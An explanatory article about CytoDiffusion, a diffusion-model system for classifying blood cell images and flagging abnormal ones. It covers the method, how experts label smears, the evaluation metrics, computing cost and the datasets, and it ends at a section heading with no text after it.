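# CytoDiffusion, a generative AI system that classifies blood cells and flags abnormal ones

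## What was reported, and how blood smears are read

CytoDiffusion is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that sorts microscope images of single blood cells into types and flags cells that look unfamiliar. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind image generators such as DALL-E. Diffusion models learn by predicting the random noise that has been added to images. Researchers from the University of Cambridge, University College London and Queen Mary University of London led its development. They want it to help laboratories find the cells that point to leukaemia and other blood diseases, which specialists now do largely by eye.

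The team first described CytoDiffusion in August 2024 in a preprint, *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (2024), which had not yet passed a journal's peer review. The reviewed article, *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* by Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2025), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 19 November 2025. The team kept its main claims and tested them on more image collections, using three instead of two for the search for unfamiliar cells and four instead of one for the trials with few training images. They also dropped the phrase "superhuman uncertainty quantification" from the abstract, though they still wrote that the system surpasses clinical experts at quantifying uncertainty.

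News coverage began with a University of Cambridge press release issued the same day, *AI tool spots blood cell abnormalities missed by doctors* (2025). Freeman (2025) covered the work for *Physics World* on 4 December in *Generative AI model detects blood cell abnormalities*. More coverage followed in January 2026, including a B2B News (2026) item of 16 January that repeats the researchers' quotations from the November release. The work had been public since August 2024.

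According to the release, the system has "greater accuracy and reliability than human experts". Simon Deltadahl, the Cambridge PhD student who is the article's first author, described its accuracy more modestly in the University of Cambridge's longer account, as "slightly better than humans". That account also says that CytoDiffusion, which was trained on over half a million images, detects abnormal cells linked to leukaemia with far greater sensitivity than existing systems and can indicate when it is uncertain. The researchers say it does not replace clinicians. They want it to handle routine cases and pass unusual ones to a person.

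The headline about abnormalities "missed by doctors" goes further than the article, which reports no experiment in which CytoDiffusion found an abnormal cell that doctors had overlooked. The article's table of classification accuracy compares the system only with other AI models, and the main comparison with experts concerns confidence. The leukaemia claim is based on a comparison with one general-purpose image classifier that the team itself trained.

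The imaging working group of BloodCounts!, an international consortium, developed CytoDiffusion, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Generative AI to spot blood cell abnormalities missed by doctors*, a reprint of the full release. Carola-Bibiane Schönlieb, a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, leads the consortium, and the University of Cambridge lists member organisations in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ghana, The Gambia, India and Singapore. The consortium works less with images than with the full blood count, the routine test in which a machine measures the cells in a tube of blood. The machine takes thousands of measurements per patient, but only about 20 go into the patient's file. BloodCounts! trains models on the rest to find people at high risk of a disease and to spot outbreaks of infection in a region.

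The Trinity Challenge, a competition for ways to detect outbreaks early, pledged the consortium £1 million for that second aim. In NIHR Cambridge BRC's *BloodCounts! Consortium wins Trinity Challenge Prize for breakthrough in infectious disease detection* (2021), Nicholas Gleadall of the University of Cambridge said the team had rescued the raw data of 2.8 million blood counts during the pandemic. Cambridge CARES's *BloodCounts!* describes a newer branch in Singapore, with funding from a programme that Singapore announced in June 2026. The researchers there plan to build a large model of raw blood count data, supplemented by smear images, and to try it first on stroke and lung cancer.

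### From a drop of blood to a diagnosis

Most blood samples are never examined under a microscope. A machine counts the cells, and staff look further only when a result triggers a rule. *Real-World Evaluation of the Sysmex XN-9100 WDF–WPC Workflow* (Romano, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a university hospital in Florence, whose laboratory ran 75,882 full blood counts with a breakdown of white cells between February and June 2025. A haematologist (a specialist in blood) reviewed smears from 4,531 of these samples, about 6%. Of those, 555 contained blasts, immature cells that raise the suspicion of leukaemia, and another 559 contained atypical lymphocytes.

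To make a blood smear, a technician or a machine spreads a drop of blood thinly on a glass slide, lets it dry and stains it. The stain turns the nuclei purple and gives the surrounding cytoplasm and any granules in it other colours. A reader then works across the thin part of the smear, counting the white cells by type. In *Time‐Dependent EDTA Effect on Leukocyte Differential Count and Morphology*, two biomedical scientists each counted 100 white cells at a magnification of 1,000. The laboratory averaged their counts and brought in more readers when the two differed substantially. Some laboratories now read smears on a screen. For *BloodImage*, researchers at the Royal London Hospital scanned machine-made smears, and two haematologists outlined the regions with blasts.

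Readers go by morphology, meaning the size, shape, colour and internal structure of a cell. Healthy blood holds five main types of white cell:

- Neutrophils are usually the most common. They have a nucleus in several lobes and fine, pale granules.
- Lymphocytes are mostly small, with a round, dense nucleus that nearly fills the cell.
- Monocytes are large, with a folded nucleus and greyish-blue cytoplasm that often contains small clear bubbles.
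- Eosinophils carry coarse orange-red granules.
- Basophils are the rarest, and dark granules often hide their nucleus.

The smear also shows red cells, which have no nucleus, and platelets, the small fragments that help blood to clot. Sick patients may also have immature cells in their blood. Immature granulocytes develop into neutrophils and related cells. Erythroblasts are immature red cells that still have a nucleus, and they do not normally circulate in adults. Blasts are cells at an even earlier stage. They are normally found in the bone marrow, where blood cells form, and healthy people have few or none in their blood. In leukaemia, blasts can multiply and spill into the blood.

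A patient with blasts on a smear may not have leukaemia, because a severe infection or a drug that stimulates the marrow can also push a few into the blood. Some leukaemias show no blasts. In chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, for example, the cancerous cells look much like mature lymphocytes. Doctors therefore follow up a suspicious smear with further tests. They take a sample of bone marrow and count the blasts in it. Flow cytometry, which tags cells with fluorescent antibodies and runs them past a laser one at a time, shows which proteins the cells carry and so which family they belong to. Genetic tests look for the mutations and rearranged chromosomes that define particular diseases and guide treatment. Genetic results usually take weeks (Vicente, Luna and colleagues, 2024, *WHO/ICC Classification for Myelodysplastic Neoplasms/Syndromes Performs Better for Subtype Cytomorphological Diagnosis?*),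 so urgent decisions rest on what the cells look like.

Small numbers of blasts matter most in myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of marrow cancers that can turn into acute leukaemia. Under the World Health Organization's 2022 rules, a patient is in the low-blast group when blasts make up less than 2% of white cells in the blood and less than 5% of cells in the marrow. A blast level of 2% to 4% in the blood points to the next group, and 5% to 19% points to a more serious one. On a count of 200 white cells, 2% is four cells, so a single cell can decide the group.

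### How far experts disagree

Vicente and colleagues tested how reliably specialists produce such counts. Thirteen haematologists from eight Spanish hospitals read the same slides from 44 patients with myelodysplastic syndromes, without seeing one another's results. Their agreement on the percentage of blasts in the blood, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.45, where 1 means that all readers give the same figure for each patient. This means that, roughly, less than half of the variation in the readings came from real differences between patients. Agreement was better for marrow counts, at 0.68. Agreement on whether a patient's blood blast percentage was between 2% and 4% was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

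Part of this variation comes from chance in sampling. If 2% of a patient's white cells are blasts, a flawless reader who counts 200 cells will find between one and eight blasts, or 0.5% to 4%, about 19 times in 20. That range crosses the line between two groups. Deltadahl remarked that humans cannot look at all the cells in a smear, and a machine that counted thousands would remove most of this variation. The study also drew on hard cases. Readers would disagree less about a patient with florid acute leukaemia, whose blood is full of blasts.

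Sampling can't explain all of the disagreement, because experts often disagree about whether the same cell is a blast. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, used 748 images of white cells that three specialists at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had sorted into blasts and non-blasts. All three agreed on 547, or 73%. About half the images showed blasts, so this figure can't be used to estimate the error rate on routine smears.

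CytoDiffusion's own data had the same problem. According to the preprint, two further experts reviewed 816 images on which a model's prediction differed from the existing label, and they changed the label on 407. Half is a high proportion, even though this selection favours doubtful cases.

Reading smears is harder when the cells being sought are rare. Lyu and colleagues asked medical professionals and novices to identify blasts while varying how often blasts appeared. When blasts were rare and participants were told after each answer whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell a blast, though the shift was smaller among the professionals. Without that feedback, the shift largely disappeared.

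This complicates the claim that a system beats experts. Deltadahl and colleagues write that the task "lacks a definitive ground truth" because some cell classes are defined only by experts recognising them by sight, with nothing objective to check them against. When experts supply the correct answers, a system can agree with their consensus more often than a single expert does, but it cannot show that the consensus was wrong. Showing that would require an outside standard, such as flow cytometry or the patient's eventual diagnosis.

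### Two ways to build a classifier

Most earlier AI systems for blood cells are discriminative classifiers, which learn only what separates the labelled classes. If orange granules are enough to tell eosinophils from neutrophils in the training images, the model need not learn anything else about eosinophils. This approach works well on images similar to the training images, and Deltadahl and colleagues accept that the best discriminative models come close to human performance at sorting cells into predefined classes.

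A model can be unreliable if it tells classes apart by an incidental feature of its training images. In the University of Cambridge's feature on BloodCounts!, Michael Roberts, one of the senior authors, gives an example from chest X-rays. Some X-rays carry text that records whether the patient was lying down. Patients who are lying down tend to be sicker, so a model can learn to rely on the text instead of the lungs.

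A generative classifier learns what each class looks like as a whole and assigns an image to the class that best accounts for it. To model eosinophils, it has to capture the nucleus, cytoplasm, outline and range of normal variation as well as the granules. Deltadahl and colleagues expect a change of microscope to do less harm to a model that relies on many features. They also expect a cell of an unknown type to stand out because it fits none of the learned classes well. A discriminative model learns only the borders between known classes, so it places every image in one of them and has no built-in way to flag an unknown type.

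These are reasons to expect an advantage, but only experiments can show whether it exists. The generative approach also has drawbacks. The model must learn many details irrelevant to cell type, and CytoDiffusion has to test an image against each candidate class in turn, which takes time. The experts' disagreements still affect it, because it learns what a blast looks like from images that experts have labelled as blasts.

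### How to score a classifier

The counts from Florence also illustrate the usual measures. The blood-counting machine there flags a sample when it detects possible blasts or abnormal lymphocytes. Romano and colleagues compared that flag with what the haematologist saw on the smear.

| | Abnormal smear | Normal smear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine raised the flag | 983 | 1,747 | 2,730 |
| Machine raised no flag | 131 | 1,670 | 1,801 |
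| Total | 1,114 | 3,417 | 4,531 |

Sensitivity, the share of abnormal samples that the system flags, was 88% (983 of 1,114). Specificity, the share of normal samples that it does not flag, was 49% (1,670 of 3,417). Of the 2,730 flagged samples, 983 (36%) were abnormal, a share that would fall if abnormal samples were rarer. The study has no smear readings for the other 71,351 blood counts, so these percentages hold only for samples that some rule had already singled out.

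Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the machine got right, was 59%. A machine that never raised a flag would have scored 75%, because three quarters of the smears were normal. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy within each class, so that common classes don't count for more than rare ones. By this measure the machine scores about 69% (the mean of 88% and 49%), and one that never raised a flag would score 50%. With ten cell types, balanced accuracy is the average of ten accuracies. The correction matters for blood cells because neutrophils are plentiful and the cells that matter most to a diagnosis are often scarce.

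Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold for flagging a sample. The Florence machine gives each sample a score from 0 to 300 and flags it at 100 or more. Raising the threshold to 130 would have lowered sensitivity to 75% and raised specificity to 63%. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The machine's AUC was 0.75.

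### What the authors ask of such a system

Deltadahl and colleagues argue that accuracy on familiar images is too narrow a test, and they name five properties that a clinical system should have. They drew up the list themselves, and it suits the strengths they expect of a generative model. It does not include speed or any effect on patients.

1. The system should tolerate domain shift, a difference between the training images and those it meets later. Hospitals use different microscopes, cameras and stains, and a model that works only on the equipment it learned from is of little use elsewhere.
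2. It should learn from few examples. Expert labels are expensive, and some cell types are so rare that even a large hospital will have few images of them. The need grows if laboratories want finer divisions, such as separate classes for different kinds of blast.
3. It should be interpretable where possible, so that a haematologist can check whether a decision rests on real features of the cell or on an artefact of the slide.
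4. It should recognise cells unlike any in its training. A patient's abnormal cells may fit no standard class, and a system that forces them into the nearest one could hide the very finding that matters.
5. It should attach a measure of uncertainty to each decision. A laboratory could then let the system process the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person, but only if low confidence really does go with a higher risk of error.

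## How a diffusion model is made to classify cells

CytoDiffusion is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model that turns written descriptions into pictures, retrained on images of blood cells. To classify a cell, it does the task it was trained on, estimating the noise in a noisy picture, rather than generating a new picture.

### Adding noise and predicting it

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of an image rather than directly on its pixels. A separate network, the encoder, converts the image into a smaller grid of numbers called its latent representation. CytoDiffusion takes a colour image of 360 × 360 pixels, or 388,800 numbers, and the encoder reduces it to a 45 × 45 grid with four numbers at each position, or 8,100 in all. A matching decoder can turn the grid back into an image.

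During training, the software picks an image, a noise level and a fresh set of random numbers from a bell curve, one for each number in the grid. It then mixes the image and the noise:

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here z₀ is the compressed image, ε is the noise and zₜ is the mixture. As the step t runs from 1 to 1,000, aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the mixture is almost all image at early steps and almost all noise at late ones. When aₜ is 0.25, each number in the grid is half its original value plus 0.87 times the noise.

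The network receives the mixture, the step and a class label such as "eosinophil", and outputs an estimate of ε. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the noise actually added. The mixture and the noise together determine the clean image, so a network that estimates the noise well must have learned what such cells look like. The model generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, but classification needs only the noise estimates.

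### From prediction errors to a cell type

In March 2023, two papers showed that a trained diffusion model can classify images without further training: *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) and *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023). Both added noise to a picture, had the model predict that noise once for each candidate label, and chose the label with the smallest error. If the picture shows a cat, the model should predict the noise more accurately with the label "cat" than with the label "truck". Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trace the broader idea of classifying with a model of each class back at least to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1936.

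The justification comes from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that an image x belongs to class c:

p(c | x) = p(x | c) · p(c) / p(x)

The term p(x | c) is the likelihood, or how probable this image is among images of class c. The prior, p(c), is how common the class is, regardless of the image. The last term, p(x), is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If all classes are equally common, the best choice is the class with the highest likelihood.

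A diffusion model cannot compute that likelihood exactly, because it would have to add up every possible route from pure noise to the image. Theory does supply a lower bound on the likelihood's logarithm, and the bound consists mostly of noise-prediction errors: the smaller the errors, the higher the bound. CytoDiffusion therefore uses the errors in place of the likelihood. Its decision rule is:

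chosen class = the c that minimises the average of wₜ · ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

The hat marks the model's estimate. The double bars with the square mean squaring the difference at each position in the grid and adding up the results. The weight wₜ sets how much each noise level counts, and the average covers many random steps and noise draws.

This average differs from a true likelihood in several ways. The bound may lie further below the true value for one class than for another. A finite number of draws gives only an estimate of the average. The weights also differ from those of the exact bound, which improves classification. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues reached 77.5% accuracy with equal weights and 71.6% with the weights of the exact bound. It is therefore safer to treat the errors as scores that rank the classes than as probabilities.

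### The assumption that all classes are equally common

Deltadahl and colleagues give every class the same prior probability, although some blood cells are far more common than others. Suppose that 60% of a person's white cells are neutrophils and 0.5% are basophils, a ratio of 120 to 1, and that one cell's appearance is ten times as likely among basophils as among neutrophils. Equal priors give odds of 10 to 1 that the cell is a basophil, but using the real proportions gives odds of 12 to 1 that it is a neutrophil.

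Such mistakes can inflate the count of a rare class when another class is much larger. Among 1,000 of this person's white cells, 600 are neutrophils and five are basophils. If the system mistakes 1% of the neutrophils for basophils and finds all the real basophils, it reports 11 basophils instead of five.

Equal priors help the system detect rare cells. With a prior taken from healthy blood, it would treat blasts as nearly impossible and need overwhelming evidence to report one. In a search for leukaemia, a false alarm leads to a second look, while a missed blast may delay a diagnosis. Equal priors also suit balanced accuracy, a measure the team uses for many of its results, because it gives every class equal weight. With exact likelihoods, no rule could achieve a higher balanced accuracy. Because of this equal weighting, however, a high balanced accuracy doesn't guarantee accurate cell counts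 for an ordinary patient.

Clark and Jaini had to assume equal priors because they had no labelled examples from which to estimate them. A laboratory using CytoDiffusion could add realistic priors without retraining the model, by favouring each class according to the logarithm of its frequency. The laboratory would first need labelled cells to estimate how many units of error correspond to one unit of log likelihood.

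### Discarding classes round by round

The obvious way to estimate the average errors is to draw separate noise for each class, many times over. Li and colleagues found that even thousands of draws did not separate classes reliably this way, because the error depends far more on the noise than on the label. Their solution was to use the same noise for every class and look only at the differences. CytoDiffusion does the same and adds an elimination procedure modelled on that of Clark and Jaini:

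1. Pick a random step and random noise, and add the noise to the compressed image.
2. Predict the noise once for each class still in the running, and store the weighted errors.
3. After at least 20 rounds, compare the classes with paired t-tests and discard any class whose error is higher than the leader's with a P value below 0.002.
4. Stop when one class is left or after 2,000 rounds, and choose the class with the lowest average error.

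A paired t-test takes the difference between two classes in each round, averages these differences and divides the average by its uncertainty. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two classes really fitted the image equally well.

An invented example with three classes and five rounds shows why the pairing matters. The image shows an eosinophil, and the numbers are weighted errors.

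| Round | Eosinophil | Neutrophil | Lymphocyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.218 | 0.247 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.485 | 0.522 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.147 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 0.362 | 0.360 | 0.401 |
| 5 | 0.298 | 0.310 | 0.337 |
| Average | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.335 |

The eosinophil has the lowest average error, 0.007 below the neutrophil's. That gap is small compared with the variation in the eosinophil's error, which ranges from 0.135 to 0.480 depending on the noise. Within each round, though, the differences between cell types are steady. The lymphocyte's error is always 0.033 to 0.042 higher than the eosinophil's (t ≈ 26, P ≈ 0.00001). The neutrophil's ranges from 0.002 lower to 0.012 higher than the eosinophil's (t = 2.7, P = 0.055).

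By the threshold alone, the lymphocyte would already be out and the neutrophil would stay. The real procedure discards nothing before round 20. If the same pattern continued until then, the neutrophil would go too, and the system would answer "eosinophil". With separate noise for each class, it would take about 7,000 rounds to separate eosinophil from neutrophil at the same threshold, far beyond the limit of 2,000. (The gap between the two lowest errors is also the basis of CytoDiffusion's confidence score.)

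In round 4 the neutrophil has the lowest error, so a system that used only that round would have given the wrong answer. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Noise Matters*, call this weakness noise instability and note that earlier diffusion classifiers average over hundreds of draws to control it. Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, count each round as one vote instead, which in the example would give the eosinophil four votes to one. On chest X-rays, voting was more accurate than averaging. Favero, Saremi and colleagues suggest that very noisy rounds produce large, erratic errors that distort an average.

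On a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Clark and Jaini found that sharing the noise cut the number of predictions about 100-fold, and that discarding classes early cut it by another factor of eight to ten.

Both teams acknowledge that the errors do not satisfy the t-test's assumptions, and repeating the test after every round makes it more likely that the correct class will be eliminated by chance. The strict threshold and the minimum of 20 rounds are meant to limit this risk. The preprint of *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* reports that starting the tests after five rounds instead of 20 made little difference. A threshold ten times stricter, 0.0002, brought accuracy close to the level without elimination, so the chosen threshold trades a little accuracy for speed.

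### Adapting Stable Diffusion to blood cells

Stable Diffusion normally receives its instructions as text, which another network converts into a matrix of 77 × 768 numbers. Deltadahl and colleagues instead filled the matrix with a code for the cell type. The code is a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the class. They padded this row to 768 numbers and repeated it 77 times. CytoDiffusion's results therefore don't depend on whether the text network learned a useful meaning for "erythroblast".

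A general image generator needs retraining for medical work. Favero and colleagues tested a later version of Stable Diffusion on two tasks, each with two equally common answers, so guessing would score 50%. Without retraining, it scored 49% on chest X-rays and 40% on skin lesions. After retraining on such images, it scored 85% and 95%.

For the standard accuracy tests, the Cambridge-led team trained each model for 72,000 steps of ten images each, or 720,000 image views including repeats. The software randomly rotated and flipped the images and shifted their colours, because a cell on a slide has no right way up and colours vary with the stain. The software also used Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and blends their class codes to match.

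Unless otherwise stated, the experiments in the preprint start from the public Stable Diffusion 1.5 model. The preprint describes training on the large unlabelled image collection for a different purpose, which was to build a model to find labels that might be wrong. The University of Cambridge's statement that CytoDiffusion was trained on over half a million images therefore needs qualification.

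The software rotates and flips images during classification too, which spoils the corners. The cell usually sits in the middle, so the software counts errors only within 20 grid positions of the centre, a circle that covers about 62% of the 45 × 45 grid. This also excludes much of the background, where a neighbouring red cell or a speck of stain could affect the result.

To set the weights wₜ, the team fitted a curve to how much the errors scatter at each noise level and divided by it, so that levels with more scatter count for less. A step about two thirds of the way to pure noise gets roughly a sixth of the weight of a step with almost no noise. To compare weighting rules, the team used a model trained on only 20 images per class and switched off the elimination procedure.

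| Weighting rule | Accuracy after 1,000 rounds | Mean accuracy over nine settings, from 1 to 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve (the team's choice) | 95.04% | 88.05% |
| Errors standardised within each round | 95.04% | 87.43% |
| Ranks in place of errors | 94.67% | 86.89% |
| Weights learned by logistic regression | 94.58% | 87.61% |
| Equal weights | 93.71% | 87.04% |
| Exponential decay | 92.87% | 86.42% |

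At 1,000 rounds, the fitted curve beats equal weights by 1.3 percentage points (0.950 against 0.937), but standardising the errors works just as well and needs no fitting. The curve had an advantage in this test because the team fitted it to validation images from the same experiment. According to the preprint, it also worked well on other collections. Exponential decay, which came last, is a version of the rule Clark and Jaini designed for everyday photographs.

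### What it costs to classify a cell

CytoDiffusion processes an image once per remaining class in every round, while a discriminative classifier processes it only once, so the amount of computation grows with the number of classes. Deltadahl and colleagues report an average of 42 rounds per image at 0.043 seconds each, or about 1.8 seconds per cell. Since every image gets at least 20 rounds, at most about 1% of images could have reached the limit of 2,000 rounds, which would take nearly a minute and a half at the average speed.

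At 1.8 seconds per cell, a standard count of 200 white cells takes six minutes, and a count of 5,000 takes two and a half hours. The Florence laboratory reviewed 4,531 smears in about five months. One processor would take 19 days to classify 200 cells from each smear. Classifying 5,000 from each would reduce sampling error but take about 470 days, so the laboratory would need at least four processors running around the clock to finish in the same five months.

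CytoDiffusion is still fast for a diffusion classifier. Li and colleagues' classifier took about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet picture, with 1,000 candidate classes. Favero and colleagues' classifier took 3.72 seconds on a data-centre processor, with only two classes but a fixed 501 rounds. CytoDiffusion saves time by having around ten classes and stopping early on easy images.

The team proposes speeding up CytoDiffusion with more efficient code, spreading images over several processors, newer hardware, and distillation, which trains a faster model to reproduce the outputs of a slower one. None of these methods is specific to blood cells, and the team does not report testing them in the article.

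It also points to hierarchical pruning, which *Just Leaf It* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2024) tested on ImageNet. The method arranges the classes in a tree, with broad groups such as "animal" near the top. It first compares the broad groups using only a few noise draws, keeps the most promising branches and moves down a level. The full procedure then runs only on the individual classes that remain. This cut running time by up to 60% at similar accuracy. With milder pruning, the method took about as long as classification without pruning and was slightly more accurate, at 65.16% against 64.90%.

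With ten cell types there is little to prune, but the team has in mind finer divisions, such as separate classes for myeloblasts, lymphoblasts and monoblasts, which are blasts of different cell families. The method could use a tree to decide first whether a cell is a blast and then which kind. The risk is that if it wrongly discards the blast branch, it can no longer choose any of the blast classes.

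Another approach is to choose better noise. Wang and Chen trained a noise pattern for each image collection and a small network that adjusts it to each image, so that the noise covers the parts that distinguish the classes. One such pattern, learned from two labelled images per class, gave higher mean accuracy across eight collections than averaging over five random draws of noise. They tested it on everyday photographs, textures and satellite images, but not on cells. Li and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, in which a fast discriminative model first rules out the clearly wrong classes. This saved time and raised accuracy in their tests.

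### Do generative classifiers avoid misleading shortcuts?

Deltadahl and colleagues accept a slower method because they expect a model of the whole cell to resist misleading clues in its training images.

The best test of that expectation comes from Li, Kumar and Pathak, who compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five datasets that contain misleading clues or a change of setting. The closest to blood smears is Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue. The models trained on slides from three hospitals and were tested on slides from another, where the diffusion classifier got 90.8% right, compared with 78.3% for the best discriminative method. In Waterbirds, most training pictures show water birds on water backgrounds and land birds on land backgrounds. The diffusion classifier's accuracy on the hardest group was 79.4%, compared with 32.9% for the best discriminative method.

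The generative approach did better on all five, though sometimes only slightly. In classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, where few of the blond people are men, its accuracy on the hardest group was 69.4% against 68.9%. In detecting abusive comments, it did better on the hardest group (61.4% against 58.1%) but far worse on comments like those in its training data (79.8% against 90.6%).

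Li, Kumar and Pathak also looked into the cause. Once a discriminative model can use a misleading clue to classify most training examples confidently, it learns almost nothing more from those examples. On the text task, they tracked how strongly each example still changed the model. The effect of the typical examples soon vanished in the discriminative model but persisted throughout training in the generative one. They ruled out model size because larger discriminative models did no better.

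The analysis also shows where the generative approach fails. It used a simplified mathematical setting in which each example had one genuine feature, one misleading feature that agreed with the class 90% of the time, and many irrelevant ones. When the genuine feature varied little within a class, the generative method gave the misleading one almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while the discriminative method needed thousands. When the genuine feature varied four times as much, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one, both on familiar data and on the hard cases.

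A generative classifier learns misleading features along with genuine ones and relies most on whichever are most consistent within a class. This should help it identify eosinophils, which reliably have orange granules, but may help less with blasts, which vary in size, shape and nucleus. If every training image of a rare cell came from one laboratory with an unusual stain, the stain would be the most consistent feature, and nothing in the method would stop the model from using it.

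Other results are mixed. Li and colleagues' diffusion classifier reached 30.2% accuracy on photographs selected because a standard discriminative model had misclassified them, against 20.8% for the best discriminative model trained on the same data. It showed no such advantage on two other sets of unfamiliar photographs. Clark and Jaini found that diffusion models, much like people, classify objects by shape even when texture suggests something else. This usually helps with everyday objects, but texture, such as that created by granules, can be decisive in identifying blood cells.

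*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on matching pictures to descriptions. The models did well on pictures they had generated themselves and much worse on pictures from another version. The newest version, which was the best of the three at generating images, was the most sensitive to this change and did worse than the older ones on real images. Using 5% of the target data to adjust the weights of the noise levels recovered much of the loss. A hospital whose microscope differs from those used in training might therefore need some labelled images of its own to refit CytoDiffusion's weighting curve.

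Favero and colleagues found that diffusion classifiers brought no gain in accuracy on medical images. Their best one scored 86.1% on chest X-rays, against 91.6% for the best discriminative model, and 94.8% against 95.9% on skin lesions. They had done little tuning, and they did not test a change of hospital or equipment, where the theory predicts that diffusion classifiers have an advantage. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) reports that a modified training method made a diffusion classifier more accurate, faster and more robust to unfamiliar images than ordinary diffusion training did.

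Differences in earlier training also make these findings harder to apply to CytoDiffusion. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained all their models from scratch so that none had a head start. CytoDiffusion builds on Stable Diffusion, which had already learned from a vast collection of captioned pictures, while the discriminative models in the team's comparisons were first trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection. If CytoDiffusion copes better with a new microscope, part of that advantage may come from Stable Diffusion's larger training set rather than from the generative method.

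## The images and how they were labelled

The team built CytoDiffusion on Stable Diffusion, a model already trained on general images. For blood cells, they used five datasets of single-cell images. They made one of these, CytoData, and other groups had published the rest. The datasets differ in who gave the blood, how the laboratory stained it and who labelled the cells, which affects how much a good score on each one means.

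### CytoData

CytoData holds 559,808 images from 2,904 blood smears at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge. That averages about 193 images per smear, close to the 200 white cells of a standard count. All the images come from the CellaVision DM9600, a machine that scans a stained smear and photographs each cell it finds. Deltadahl and colleagues report the number of smears but not the number of patients, and some patients may have provided several smears.

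Fewer than 1% of the images (4,996) have labels. The labelled images fall into ten classes: the five main types of white cell, immature granulocytes, blasts, erythroblasts, platelets and artefacts. Cell-finding software sometimes picks out a speck of stain or a damaged cell by mistake, and a classifier without an artefact class has to assign it to a cell type. None of the four public collections has an artefact class.

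In the preprint, the classes ranged from 103 to 1,425 images. For the published accuracy test, the team set aside 20% of the labelled images, or about 1,000. A class of 103 would contribute about 20 of those, so one mistake would lower the accuracy for that class by about five percentage points and the balanced accuracy over all ten classes by about half a point.

### The four public collections

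Two of the public collections have detailed descriptions of their donors. Acevedo, Merino and colleagues collected PBC at the Hospital Clinic of Barcelona between 2015 and 2019 and describe it in *A dataset of microscopic peripheral blood cell images* (2020). The collection that the Cambridge-led team calls Bodzas comes from Ostrava in the Czech Republic, and Bodzas, Kodytek and Zidek describe it in *A high-resolution large-scale dataset of pathological and normal white blood cells* (2023). The Cambridge-led team uses the other two, Raabin-WBC and LISC, mainly to test how CytoDiffusion performs when the equipment changes.

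| Collection | Images | Classes | Equipment and donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raabin-WBC | 16,633 | 5 | One part, Test-B (2,119 images), comes from a different microscope and camera than the training images |
| LISC | 257 | 5 | Microscope, camera and stain all differ from those of the Raabin-WBC training images; lower resolution |
| PBC | 17,092 | 8 | CellaVision DM96, an earlier model of the CytoData machine; automatic staining; donors without infection, blood disease or cancer |
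| Bodzas | 16,027 | 9 | Olympus microscope with a mounted camera; manual staining; 78 patients, 33 of them with acute leukaemia |

PBC's donors were healthy and taking no medication when they gave blood. The collection therefore contains no blasts, and high accuracy on it doesn't show that a model can recognise leukaemia. It does contain 1,551 erythroblasts and 2,895 immature granulocytes, which is odd for healthy people. Acevedo and colleagues call all the cells normal but note that some of the types are more common in infections and in anaemias where the marrow is making new red cells. The collection gives a model plenty of examples of each type, but its proportions are very different from those of ordinary blood, with almost as many eosinophils (3,117) as neutrophils (3,329).

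The Bodzas collection is the better one for leukaemia. It has 5,091 blasts from 18 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and 15 with acute lymphoid leukaemia. Flow cytometry had determined whether the blasts were myeloid or lymphoid, so the division into myeloblasts and lymphoblasts does not depend on appearance alone. A trained person, supervised by an expert, still decided by eye which cells were blasts. For CytoData, experts labelled the blasts entirely by eye.

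Bodzas and colleagues chose manual staining because, they argue, images from automatic analysers such as CellaVision may not capture how much hand-stained smears vary. This criticism applies to both PBC and CytoData, which makes the Bodzas dataset a useful test for a model trained on CytoData.

Raabin-WBC and LISC cover only the five main types of white cell. A model that is trained on one and does well on the other can sort mature cells imaged with new equipment, but it may still fail on blasts, which neither collection includes.

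### How six experts labelled CytoData

Six haematology experts, with 5 to 34 years of experience in blood microscopy, each labelled 1,000 images. Each expert received the same 200 images and another 800 that no other expert labelled, for a total of 5,000 (the published collection has four fewer). For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as high, moderate, low or none. The team later used these ratings to compare the model's confidence with the experts'.

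Majority vote decided the labels for the 200 shared images. If the vote was tied, the label came from the most experienced expert who had labelled the image. This is a reasonable way to settle hard cases, but it covers only 4% of the labelled images. The other 4,800 started with one person's opinion, and the disagreement among specialists described earlier suggests that a vote would have overturned a fair number of those opinions.

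### Using the model to find wrong labels

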